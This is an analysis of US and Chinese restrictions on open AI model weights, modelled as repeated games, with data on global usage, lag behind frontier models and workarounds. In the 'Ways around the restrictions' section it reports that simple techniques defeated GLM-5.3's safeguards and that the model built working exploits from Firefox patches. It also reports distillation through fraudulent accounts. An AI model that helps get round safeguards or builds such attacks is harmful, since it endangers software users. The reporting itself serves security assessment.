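
### What withholding costs a buyer and a developer

In this example, a company runs a foreign open-weight model on its own servers. The figures are invented and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

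- An up-to-date model is worth $10 million a year to the company.
- Running it costs $1.5 million a year, and the developer charges $0.5 million a year for a commercial licence to new versions. The company therefore gains $8 million a year, or $24 million over three years.
- If the company gets no new versions, its old copy is worth $8 million in the first year, $6 million in the second and $4 million in the third, because its competitors pull ahead. It keeps the old copy without paying for further licences.

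Now the developer's government stops it from publishing new weights. The result depends on what the company can use instead.

| What the company can use instead | Company's change over three years | Developer's change over three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The other rival's open model, worth $9.5 million a year at the same cost | −$1.5 million | −$1.5 million |
| The same developer's hosted service, at $3 million a year | −$3 million | +$3 million |
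| Only its old copy | −$10.5 million | −$1.5 million |

If the company has a good substitute, the control costs it and the developer the same amount, and the other rival's developer gains the licence fee. If the company moves to the developer's hosted service, its whole loss goes to the developer, which runs the model for the same $1.5 million a year and keeps the rest of the price. The control harms the company much more than the developer only when the company has nothing but its old copy, in which case it loses seven times as much as the developer.

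The company is in the first row as long as one rival still publishes weights. If both stop, it moves to the second row. It moves to the third only if the governments also cut off hosted access, as Washington did with Fable 5.

If a new developer in a third country published an equivalent of the rival's open model after one year, at the same price, the company with only its old copy would lose $2.5 million instead of $10.5 million. If the developer took two years, the company would lose $5.5 million.

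## Is mutual restriction a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by cheating whatever the other does. Mutual restriction would be one if the United States and China both preferred open exchange to having both restrict exports, but each could still gain by restricting its own. Neither country fits that description well at present. Chinese developers publish weights because they benefit from it, and the United States has few open weights that China would miss. But even a modest change in the payoffs can produce a different game that calls for a different remedy.

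### The four payoffs

Suppose each government has two moves. It can release, which means letting its developers publish weights or send them abroad, or it can restrict. Game theorists have names for the four payoffs a player can get:

- T, the temptation: it restricts while the rival releases, so it can use the rival's models and keep its own at home
- R, the reward: both release
- P, the punishment: both restrict
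- S, the sucker's payoff: it releases while the rival restricts

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. The usual textbook values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China releases | China restricts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US releases | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| US restricts | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China releases, the United States gets 5 by restricting and 3 by releasing. If China restricts, the United States gets 1 by restricting and 0 by releasing. Restricting is better either way. China faces the same numbers, so both restrict and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by releasing.

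### When tit-for-tat keeps weights open

The two governments face this choice repeatedly, because developers release new models every few months. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat, one of the simplest entries, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod also worked out when cooperating is the best response to tit-for-tat.

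The answer depends on the discount factor, δ, which measures how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. It is low if a government is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. A rival using tit-for-tat responds only to the last move, so a government needs to compare just three plans:

- Always release: R + δR + δ²R + … = R ÷ (1 − δ)
- Always restrict: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP ÷ (1 − δ)
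- Restrict and release in turn: T + δS + δ²T + … = (T + δS) ÷ (1 − δ²)

Always releasing has to earn at least as much as each of the other plans. Rearranging gives two conditions:

- δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P), or always restricting pays better
- δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (R − S), or taking turns pays better

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first condition requires δ to be at least one half and the second requires it to be at least two thirds. Both have to hold, so tit-for-tat keeps weights open only if δ is at least two thirds. At δ = 0.6, taking turns earns the most, 7.8, compared with 7.5 for always releasing and 6.5 for always restricting. At δ = 0.8, always releasing earns the most, 15, compared with 13.9 for taking turns and 9 for always restricting.

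This requires little patience. If a government cares equally about all rounds and δ reflects only the chance that the game continues, a δ of two thirds means the government expects about three rounds. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so three rounds at that pace would take less than a year.

It matters more that neither player knows when the game will end. Axelrod (2000) explains that this uncertainty lets players build cooperation on reciprocity. If they knew which round was last, both would restrict in it. They would then have nothing to protect in the round before, and cooperation would unravel back to the start. A government that expects the next generation of AI to settle the rivalry is close to that position, because it gives later rounds almost no weight (its δ is near zero). The current trade truce, which the two governments last extended by only two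 months, doesn't encourage them to plan far ahead either.

### What one misread move does

Suppose both governments use tit-for-tat and both release. In round 2, Washington mistakes a Chinese release for a restriction.

| Round | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Releases | Releases |
| 2 | Releases | Releases, but Washington sees a restriction |
| 3 | Restricts | Releases |
| 4 | Releases | Restricts |
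| 5 | Restricts | Releases |

Each side is now retaliating for the other's retaliation, and neither has a reason to stop, so they average 2.5 a round instead of 3. A second mistake can end the feud or leave both sides restricting until another mistake occurs. If each side is equally prone to error, they eventually spend a quarter of all rounds in mutual release, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual restriction. The average is then 2.25, however rare the mistakes are, because when mistakes are rarer, the damage from each one lasts longer. An article in Discover on the work of the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak makes the same criticism of tit-for-tat, that it performs far worse once players make errors because it does not forgive.

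A more forgiving government sometimes releases even after its rival appears to have restricted. If both sides forgive a quarter of the time, one misreading leads to three retaliations on average before the retaliation stops. Forgiveness also weakens the punishment for cheating, so it works only between patient governments. With these payoffs, if a government forgives a share g of restrictions, δ × (1 − g) has to be at least two thirds to deter cheating. At δ = 0.9 it can safely forgive about a quarter of them, and at δ = 2/3 it can't forgive any.

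Moves on weights are easy to misread because many combine release and restriction. China's draft list makes developers file before they publish, but then lets them publish. The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026) described it as a significant move to restrict strategic assets, and said DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding abroad. Fear of hacking prompted the American order against Anthropic in June, but the order applied to every foreigner, so officials in Beijing could have thought it was aimed at them.

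Some restrictions may not be part of the prisoner's dilemma. Washington's October ban on Chinese AI in civilian agencies, for example, restricted imports, not exports. China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" in reply, according to Xinhua, though it also urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue. Either government could use that dialogue to ask what a rule is for before responding to it. They could also ignore announcements and respond to what developers publish, since anyone can check whether a company like Moonshot has uploaded a model.

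Restriction makes it harder for each country to see what the other does next. Foreign researchers can examine a published model in detail, but they learn less from a private one even if they can query it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI developers that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. In equilibrium, both race if the risk of disaster is low and advance more slowly if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be an equilibrium. A slower pace is harder to sustain if a developer can hide new capabilities for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model about firms but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

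### Release cannot be undone

Tit-for-tat depends on each side being able to withdraw its cooperation in the next round. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government can punish a rival only by withholding future models, and the rival's losses build up slowly.

Suppose the rival's punishment lowers a government's payoff by 0.5 in the first round, 1 in the second, 1.5 in the third and the full 2 (the gap between R and P) in every later round. The δ needed to deter the government from restricting permanently then rises from 0.5 to about 0.64. However, the gain from cheating would probably build up slowly too, because the rival also keeps the weights the cheater has already published.

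Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. In the best symmetric equilibrium, both raise it gradually. When payoffs vary smoothly, cooperation never reaches the efficient level, however patient the players are, because each needs something left to withhold. If this applied to weights, rivals would publish modest models first and keep back their best ones. American developers do roughly this, though for commercial reasons. Published weights also lose value with age, unlike cooperation in the paper's model, so rivals always have something new to withhold and punishment should work somewhat better than the paper predicts.

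Slow losses also give a state time to respond. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the fear of being exploited does the most to drive states into conflict. The security dilemma is that many of the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. A state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to act on the first ambiguous sign, and can choose its move after seeing the other's. A country whose rival stops publishing weights is in this position for several months, so it can wait for an explanation.

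Jervis also noted that leaders cannot bind their successors. A release therefore helps the rival's later governments, including any that are more hostile. This worry is smaller for weights than for territory or warships, because a five-year-old model will be of little use.

### An open-weight power against a closed-weight power

The textbook game gives both players the same payoffs, but the United States and China have very different things to withhold. Suppose releasing weights costs a government c, in lost secrecy or sales, and the rival's weights are worth v to it. Then T = v, R = v − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Both conditions for tit-for-tat reduce to the same one:

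δ ≥ c ÷ v

Now suppose each country loses 2 by releasing its weights, Chinese weights are worth 4 to the United States, and American weights are worth 1 to China. These numbers are invented, but it is realistic for Chinese weights to be worth more to the United States than American weights are to China.

| | China releases | China restricts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US releases | 2, −1 | −2, 1 |
| US restricts | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

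The United States needs a δ of at least 2 ÷ 4, or one half, so the threat of losing Chinese weights could keep it releasing its own. China would need a δ of 2 ÷ 1, which is impossible because δ cannot exceed 1. China would rather have both sides restrict (0) than both release (−1), so no threat to withhold American weights could persuade it to release.

There is some evidence on the size of v for each side. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a long simulated hacking exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro at advertised prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that some American companies have moved work to Chinese open models, which match closed ones on several valuable tasks at much lower prices. But the paper also reports that many users keep paying several times the open-model price, which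 suggests that switching is hard and that most American customers would not notice a Chinese cut-off. For China, v is smaller still, since even the best American open model is weaker than Moonshot's.

In the invented numbers, China loses by releasing weights, but so far releasing them seems to have brought it a net gain. A government that gains from releasing will do so whether or not its rival restricts, and this fits what happened in 2026. Moonshot published Kimi K3 about six weeks after the order against Anthropic, and Kimi K3.1 Pro about two weeks after Washington's ban on Chinese AI in civilian agencies. These releases don't look like tit-for-tat, though two cases don't prove much, especially as the company had its own reasons to publish.

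*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) treats the choice between open and closed release as a game in which each team cares about its lead over its best rival. Opening a model brings help from outside developers but also helps competitors, so a team opens only if it gains more than its best rival does. For example, suppose any team gains 5 units of progress by opening. A team far behind opens if doing so gives the leader only 2 units, while the leader stays closed if opening would give its closest rival 12.

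This model has only two players, and one side's lead is the other's deficit, so the payoffs always add up to zero. No outcome is better for both sides than another, which rules out a prisoner's dilemma. Each side's best move doesn't depend on what the other does, and a government that cares only about being ahead gains nothing from reciprocity. A prisoner's dilemma can arise only if governments also value the absolute benefit they get from foreign models, as most buyers do.

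Two other models of firms both predict that stronger AI is less likely to be released openly. In *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), a larger quality lead over open rivals makes a firm more likely to stay closed. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) predicts that developers release weaker models more openly, as Google does when it publishes smaller models and keeps its strongest ones closed. None of the three models of firms includes a government that overrules its firms for security reasons. But they suggest that China's reasons for publishing would weaken if its laboratories caught up with the frontier. The cost c would then be positive, and Washington would have no weights to bargain with.

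Washington would have to offer or threaten something else. If it could add chip sales worth 3 to China, v would rise from 1 to 4 and the condition would fall to one half, the same as for the United States. The governments already linked goods this way in 2025, when they traded chip rules against magnet licences. Linked deals also have a problem, which James Fearon analysed in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). A long horizon makes a deal easier to enforce, but it also gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms, because they will last.

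### Deadlock, if security comes first

A government may prefer to restrict even if its rival releases, and may also prefer that both restrict rather than both release. Game theorists call this deadlock. The payoffs rank T > P > R > S, where T is restricting while the rival releases, P is both restricting, R is both releasing, and S is releasing while the rival restricts. The numbers here come from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which players chose between safe and unsafe development.

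| | China releases | China restricts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US releases | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| US restricts | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

In a deadlock, both sides restrict and both are content with the result, so there is no failure of cooperation for diplomats to repair. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, advised anyone who observes conflict to check for deadlock before asking why two states failed to act on a common interest, because they may not have had one.

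An apparent deadlock can be a prisoner's dilemma if the harm builds up slowly. In the experiment, two players who always chose unsafe development could expect 68 points in total, and two safe players 59. But each unsafe choice added to the risk of losing everything. Once that risk could exceed about 13%, two safe players did better overall, even though the unsafe choice still earned more points in every round. Restrictions on weights could work the same way if each one looked sensible but together they drove foreign users to developers elsewhere.

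The American case for controls looks like deadlock, since their main purpose was to keep powerful weights out of certain countries. But the value of a restriction depends on what the rival publishes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) shows that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a similar one. In its illustrative example, skilled attackers take about 1.05 years to find a substitute and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years, so withholding the model gives attackers an advantage. Nobody has measured the real times, and restriction could still be worthwhile if it stopped many unskilled attackers. But if a Chinese laboratory publishes an equivalent model three months later, the American restriction will have delayed access by three months.

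### A stag hunt, if the rivals want the same thing

In Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, hunters who cooperate catch a stag, the outcome they all prefer. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing, so each will cooperate only if he thinks the others will. The payoffs are ordered R > T > P > S, where R is for mutual cooperation, T for defecting alone, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating alone. Releasing model weights corresponds to hunting the stag.

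| | China releases | China restricts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US releases | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US restricts | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each government's best reply is now to match its rival, releasing if the rival releases and restricting if it restricts. With these numbers, a government should release if it thinks the chance that its rival will release is at least one half. If the sucker's payoff (for releasing while the rival restricts) falls from 1 to −1, that threshold rises to three quarters. Threats help little in this game because neither side wants to cheat. Reassurance, such as an early promise to keep automatic licences, helps more.

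Officials can also miss the cooperative outcome by not considering it. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether Britain and Russia would build railways towards the Persian–Afghan border. The memorandum discussed what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built and if both did, but not if neither did, and it concluded that Britain should build.

Joint restriction could also be the stag in a stag hunt. Suppose a government loses 1 by restricting and gains 3 in security, but only if its rival restricts too, because otherwise dangerous users download the rival's model. Each government gets 2 if both restrict, a government that restricts alone gets −1, and a government that releases gets 0. Each should restrict if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will. The nuclear suppliers of the 1970s were in a similar position.

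Which of these games applies may depend on how dangerous the models are. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post about the race to build superhuman AI, a side that builds alone gains W if it stays in control and loses D if it does not. Building alone is worthwhile only if the probability of losing control is below W ÷ (W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt when that probability reaches 10%. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also conclude that the race is a stag hunt. The same arithmetic applies to releasing weights if D is the loss from a disaster that somebody causes with a published model and that harms both countries. As models get better at hacking, the probability of such a disaster rises, and at some point both governments would prefer to hold back their strongest models together.

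The two powers would then have to agree on which models to restrict. Duncan Snidal's *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) argues that scholars wrongly treat the prisoner's dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, and that coordination problems have quite different properties. In a coordination problem, both sides want a common rule but may disagree about which one, and once they agree, neither gains much by breaking it. Both countries have used a compute threshold, for example, but China's draft adds tests of size and ranking. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models an option between release and restriction, in which a developer gives a new model to defenders first and leaves attackers a generation behind.

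### Chicken, with third countries as the prize

Both governments also want other countries to adopt their technology. Commey compares their policies and finds that Washington promotes exports of a full set of American AI technology to partners, while Beijing builds open-source communities and AI capacity abroad, especially in poorer countries.

Suppose adoption by the rest of the world is a prize worth V. If both rivals release, they split it. If only one releases, it takes the whole prize, and if neither does, developers in other countries win it. Adding the prize to the textbook prisoner's dilemma gives T = 5, R = 3 + V ÷ 2, P = 1 and S = V. The result depends on how large the prize is:

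- If V is below 1, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.
- If V is between 1 and 4, the order becomes T > R > S > P, the game known as chicken.
- If V is above 4, releasing is the best move whatever the rival does.

China is probably in the last group, since open weights are its main way of winning foreign users while its companies are short of chips. The United States competes mostly with chips, cloud services and hosted models, so publishing weights wins it less. This is the game of chicken when V is 2:

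| | China releases | China restricts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US releases | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| US restricts | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restriction is the worst outcome for both here, because each loses the rival's models and neither wins the prize. Each would like to restrict while the other keeps supplying the world, so each has a reason to commit first and make its commitment hard to reverse. A final Chinese list would be a stronger commitment than a draft. If neither can commit and each has to guess what the other will do, each releases half the time in equilibrium, so both restrict a quarter of the time.

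If two restricting rivals can still split the prize by selling access to their hosted models, P rises to 1 + V ÷ 2, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma as long as V is below 2. Beijing has therefore made mutual restriction less harmful to itself, and a little more likely, by leaving API access outside its controls.

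## What happens to the spread of AI in the rest of the world?

In most countries people use AI through websites and apps, most of them American. Developers who download weights mostly choose Chinese models. If both powers restricted only weights, most ordinary users would notice little at first, and developers would lose the most. If the two governments also cut off hosted access, as Washington briefly did with Fable 5, many more people would be affected, but they would probably shift much of their use to whichever models were still available.

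### Who uses whose models

In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a study for the research institute RAND, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) counted visits from 135 countries to the websites of seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services. Monthly visits rose from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Chinese share jumped from 3% to 13% in two months, but by August it had fallen to about 7%. The Chinese services took more than 10% of visits in 30 countries and more than 20% in 11. They gained most in developing countries and in countries with close ties to China.

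Website visits don't capture all use. Conversable Economist's *US-China Competition for AI Markets* (2026) points out that they exclude the use of models that organisations download and run privately. A visit also counts the same whether the user asks one question or works all day.

Microsoft estimates AI use from data sent back by its own products, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and internet access. eMarketer's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* reports that, by these estimates, DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China at the end of 2025, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and about 43% in Russia. DeepSeek's share was low in North America and Europe. Republic World (2026) reported that DeepSeek did well where American services face restrictions, and that it was often popular where it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei. The estimates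 are probably least reliable in countries where people go online mainly by phone, since Microsoft has less data on use there.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, users had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times, the American ones 723 million times and the European ones 163 million times. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million downloads, about four fifths of the Chinese total.

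These figures put China's share of downloads at 56%. Data from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), reproduced in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, put it lower, at 44.2%, with American models at 27.9%. That study covers many kinds of model, including image generators, and The Decoder's figures count only downloads in a model's first year. Hugging Face (2026) reports a similar Chinese share, 41% of the past year's downloads.

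None of these counts measures how many people use a model. Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests the file, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a large model once and serves a million customers adds one. About three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. American models did better among large models than in the totals. Downloads of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super were about 17 to 20 times the target for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs.

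Developers who pay to use models through OpenRouter have also moved towards Chinese ones. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* cited a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that the share of Chinese open models rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% during 2025. In one week of March 2026 the four most-used models on the site were all Chinese, according to Lv (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*. The phrase "global usage" in both headlines overstates what OpenRouter can measure, because its customers are mostly developers who shop around and its data exclude what companies buy directly from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

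Scientific papers give a better idea of who depends on Chinese weights. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and found about 157,000 whose authors had used a language model in their research. In papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on one model family, 44% used an open-weight one, and Chinese models made up about 60% of those. But use of the Chinese models was concentrated in China. After adjustment for differences between papers, authors at Chinese institutions used Chinese open models in 37.1% of papers. Authors with no visible link to China used them in 9.2% of papers and other open models in 18.5%. Among papers that compared several models, however, 62% included Qwen. A search like this misses unpublished work in companies, and research published in 2026 may have used models chosen a year earlier.

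### How far behind the substitutes are

By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out in early November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because closed models kept improving after its release. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December and 177 days behind on 3 December. Meta's Llama 3.1, the leading open model of mid-2024, was only 71 days behind at release, so an American company that wanted to publish a model close to the frontier could probably do it again.

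Other estimates of the general gap are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months since January 2026. The forum post *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, on purpose or by accident, so private tests may better predict how a model will do on a buyer's own work. Raschka also notes that laboratories may reach a given score internally well before they release a model.

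The gap in hacking ability is wider than Raschka's general figure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported that the best open model on Epoch AI's combined cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the gap at 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In a newer test, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the Chinese model did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks. The lag was about five months, counting to the day Kimi's weights came out.

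### What buyers would lose

Raschka's two figures can be used to estimate the loss roughly. Suppose the cut-off came on 3 December 2026, the lags stayed as they were that day, and Washington did not restrict American open models. Suppose also that a rich country has servers that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, while a poor country has phones, ordinary computers and an internet connection. The table shows how many days the best model each could use would lag behind the best closed model.

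| What stops | Rich country with its own servers | Poor country without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 through hosted services; 93 on its own servers | 0 |
| Chinese downloads | 0 through hosted services; 93, rising to 177, on its own servers | 0 |
| American hosted access | 93 | 93, through Chinese services |
| Both | 93 through Chinese services; 93, rising to 177, on its own servers | 93, through Chinese services |
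| Both, and Chinese hosted access | 93, rising to 177 | 93, rising to 177, if a host elsewhere serves it; otherwise up to a year |

The closed frontier passed Kimi K3.1 Pro's level 93 days before the cut-off. American open models reach each level 177 days after the frontier, so one of them should match Kimi 177 − 93 = 84 days after the cut-off, in late February 2027. Until then the rich country keeps using its saved copy of Kimi, and its lag grows by a day each day, from 93 days to 177. After that it switches to American open models and stays about 177 days behind. Losing Chinese downloads would therefore set it back by at most 84 days on work that has to stay on its own servers. With the lags at release (64 and 175 days), the difference is 111 days.

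The loss would be much larger if Washington also restricted American open weights. Unless a third country then published a better model, the saved copy would be 93 + 365 = 458 days behind after a year.

Some buyers, such as hospitals and ministries, want their own copy of a model because they are often not allowed to send records to a foreign company. Republic World reported that Australia, Germany and the United States have tried to limit the use of DeepSeek over alleged security risks. An organisation that distrusts a Chinese service can still run Chinese weights on a machine with no connection to China. Ending downloads of Chinese weights would therefore hurt most in rich countries that are wary of China, while Chinese apps would carry on as usual in countries that are not.

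A poor country would lose little directly if it could no longer download the largest models, since it can't run them. Losing the small ones would matter more. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less (the source of the table's last figure). Google's Gemma models could replace many of Alibaba's small ones, but they would have to be adapted again for each local use.

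The zeros and 93s in the table understate the lag for people who can't pay, because free versions of chatbots often run weaker models than the paid ones. And if American services closed to foreigners, the Chinese ones might not have enough chips to replace them. As of August 2025, Chinese services received about 570 million visits a month and American ones 7.6 billion. Even if half of the American services' visits came from Americans, who would keep their access, the Chinese services would have to handle more than seven times their earlier traffic to absorb the rest. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3.

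Prices would change too. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On a set of test tasks, Kimi cost $2.11 a task and Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much, though Kimi was slower and gave longer answers, according to 송 (2026) on the Korean news site Wikitree. An agency that ran 10,000 such tasks a month would pay about $21,000 with Kimi and $59,000 with Opus. If a poor country lost all access to Chinese models, the higher prices might matter more than the delay.

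### Ways around the restrictions

Weights that are already public are the largest leak, and people with bad intentions can keep their copies. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and that the model could build complete, working attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities that month, and Epoch AI found similar skills. Its researchers had the model study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed one click from the victim, for about $1,000 each.

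Attackers would keep these tools if downloads of Chinese models stopped. Defenders who rely on open models would have to wait for better ones. Those who also lost access to American hosted models would be five to seven months behind on cyber, based on the AISI and Epoch estimates.

#### Distillation

Chinese developers can also learn from American models without getting the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the House committee on China that month.

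DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples from R1 to train the smaller models it released in January 2025. MiniMax's alleged total is sixteen times that, which is plenty for teaching a model particular skills such as coding or using software tools. DeepSeek's alleged total is less than a fifth of the 800,000. At 2,000 word-pieces each, even 16 million exchanges would come to only 32 billion, about a thousandth of the 36 trillion used for basic training of the Singapore model based on Qwen. Distillation can therefore shorten the last stage of development, but it can't replace the rest.

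Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses and details in the requests. Outsiders can't check this evidence, but the accusation is plausible because the companies had strong reasons to try and DeepSeek has openly used the method on its own models. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because a count of exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved.

American companies had already begun to restrict access. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operated. After the accusations it added tools for spotting bulk extraction and shared what it knew with other laboratories. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told federal agencies that foreign groups, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale, and said the government would share information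 with the companies. These measures work better when developers know more about their customers, so honest foreign customers can expect more identity checks too.

Third countries have a stake in this dispute because Chinese developers release their models openly. When DeepSeek or Moonshot improves a model by learning from Claude, a company in Nairobi can download the improved model a few months later. If the American measures succeeded, the best open models would probably fall further behind the best closed ones, and everybody who uses open models would be slightly worse off.

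China's draft has the same gap. Because its controls don't cover hosted access, a developer in another country could still collect a Chinese model's answers through an API and train its own model on them, though the supplier's terms of service might forbid this.

#### Offshore hosting and theft

A company in a third country can run a saved open model and sell access to it anywhere, as seven providers did with Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out. This would keep old models in use for years and matter most to countries without their own servers. But after a Chinese halt, these hosts would have no new Chinese versions to offer. China's draft would still let Moonshot run new models on its own servers abroad, but the American remote-access rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips there.

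Privately shared copies of a model can leak. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed version of a model that the French company had given to its early users. Both leaks came from outsiders whom the developer had trusted with the files, not from hackers. Such leaks become more likely as more foreign companies hold licensed copies of a closed model, which is the worry behind the storage conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule.

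A spy who steals a model would probably keep it secret, so the theft would help one government or company but not users elsewhere. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets to benefit China. The documents he stole described the chips and software that Google uses to train AI, not model weights. Such knowledge may be worth more than weights in the long run, because it helps a rival train many models.

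### How other countries are responding

Several governments are paying for national models, and many of these models include parts of Chinese ones. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build one. Officials wanted a model trained from scratch, and in January 2026 they dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, after learning that its entry reused the part of Alibaba's Qwen that processes images. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were less strict. A university in Abu Dhabi built its K2 Think model on Qwen in 2025, and Singapore's national programme for South-East Asian languages adopted Qwen as a base later that year.

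These projects would keep working after a Chinese halt because the developers already have the weights, but the developers would need another base model for the next version. Switzerland's Apertus, which two universities and the national supercomputing centre released with its training data in September 2025, does not have this problem, though it was never meant to match the largest Chinese models.

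So far users have shown little interest in European alternatives. Lambert and Brand found that the European share of newly modified models fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026. In Dunivin's sample, Mistral appeared in 0.8% of the 2026 papers that used a single model family. A halt by both powers would be a major commercial opportunity for Mistral, but to replace their models it would need far more computing power than it has had.

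Washington wants foreign governments to buy American instead. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote export packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications. A strict rule on weights would obstruct this programme, because a partner cannot run a closed American model in its own data centre unless the files are sent there. The June 2026 order also gives cautious buyers a reason to keep a second supplier. It cut off Canada and Britain along with everybody else, and an American package would not have protected them.

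In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, and its commerce ministry has promised members easier terms under its export list. These terms would matter mainly for private copies, because open releases and servers that Chinese companies run themselves would already get automatic licences. For example, a telephone company in a member country might get an unpublished Chinese model for its own data centre with less delay than a German telephone company would.

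This diplomacy may not win many users. Wang and Siler-Evans found that China holds AI talks with more countries than the United States does, and starts them earlier. They think this may help with government contracts and large corporate deals, but doubt that it much affects which chatbot people use. Price better explains what businesses choose. In the same study, Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American rivals. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, that low prices and open weights bring in users whose work improves the models and attracts more users. Most individuals use free versions, so they never see the difference in price.

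### Slower spread or redirected spread

In Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where access to American-hosted AI is restricted, people use AI anyway, and DeepSeek has about half of the market. The restrictions have shifted people to models that are some months behind. This would probably be the main effect elsewhere too, as long as one of the two powers kept its services open to foreigners.

DeepSeek's sudden rise in early 2025 suggests that some AI use would also disappear. While its traffic multiplied, visits to the American services kept growing steadily, and the other Chinese services did not lose users to it. At least some of DeepSeek's traffic therefore came from people who had not been using a rival, and some of them might stop using AI if the free service closed.

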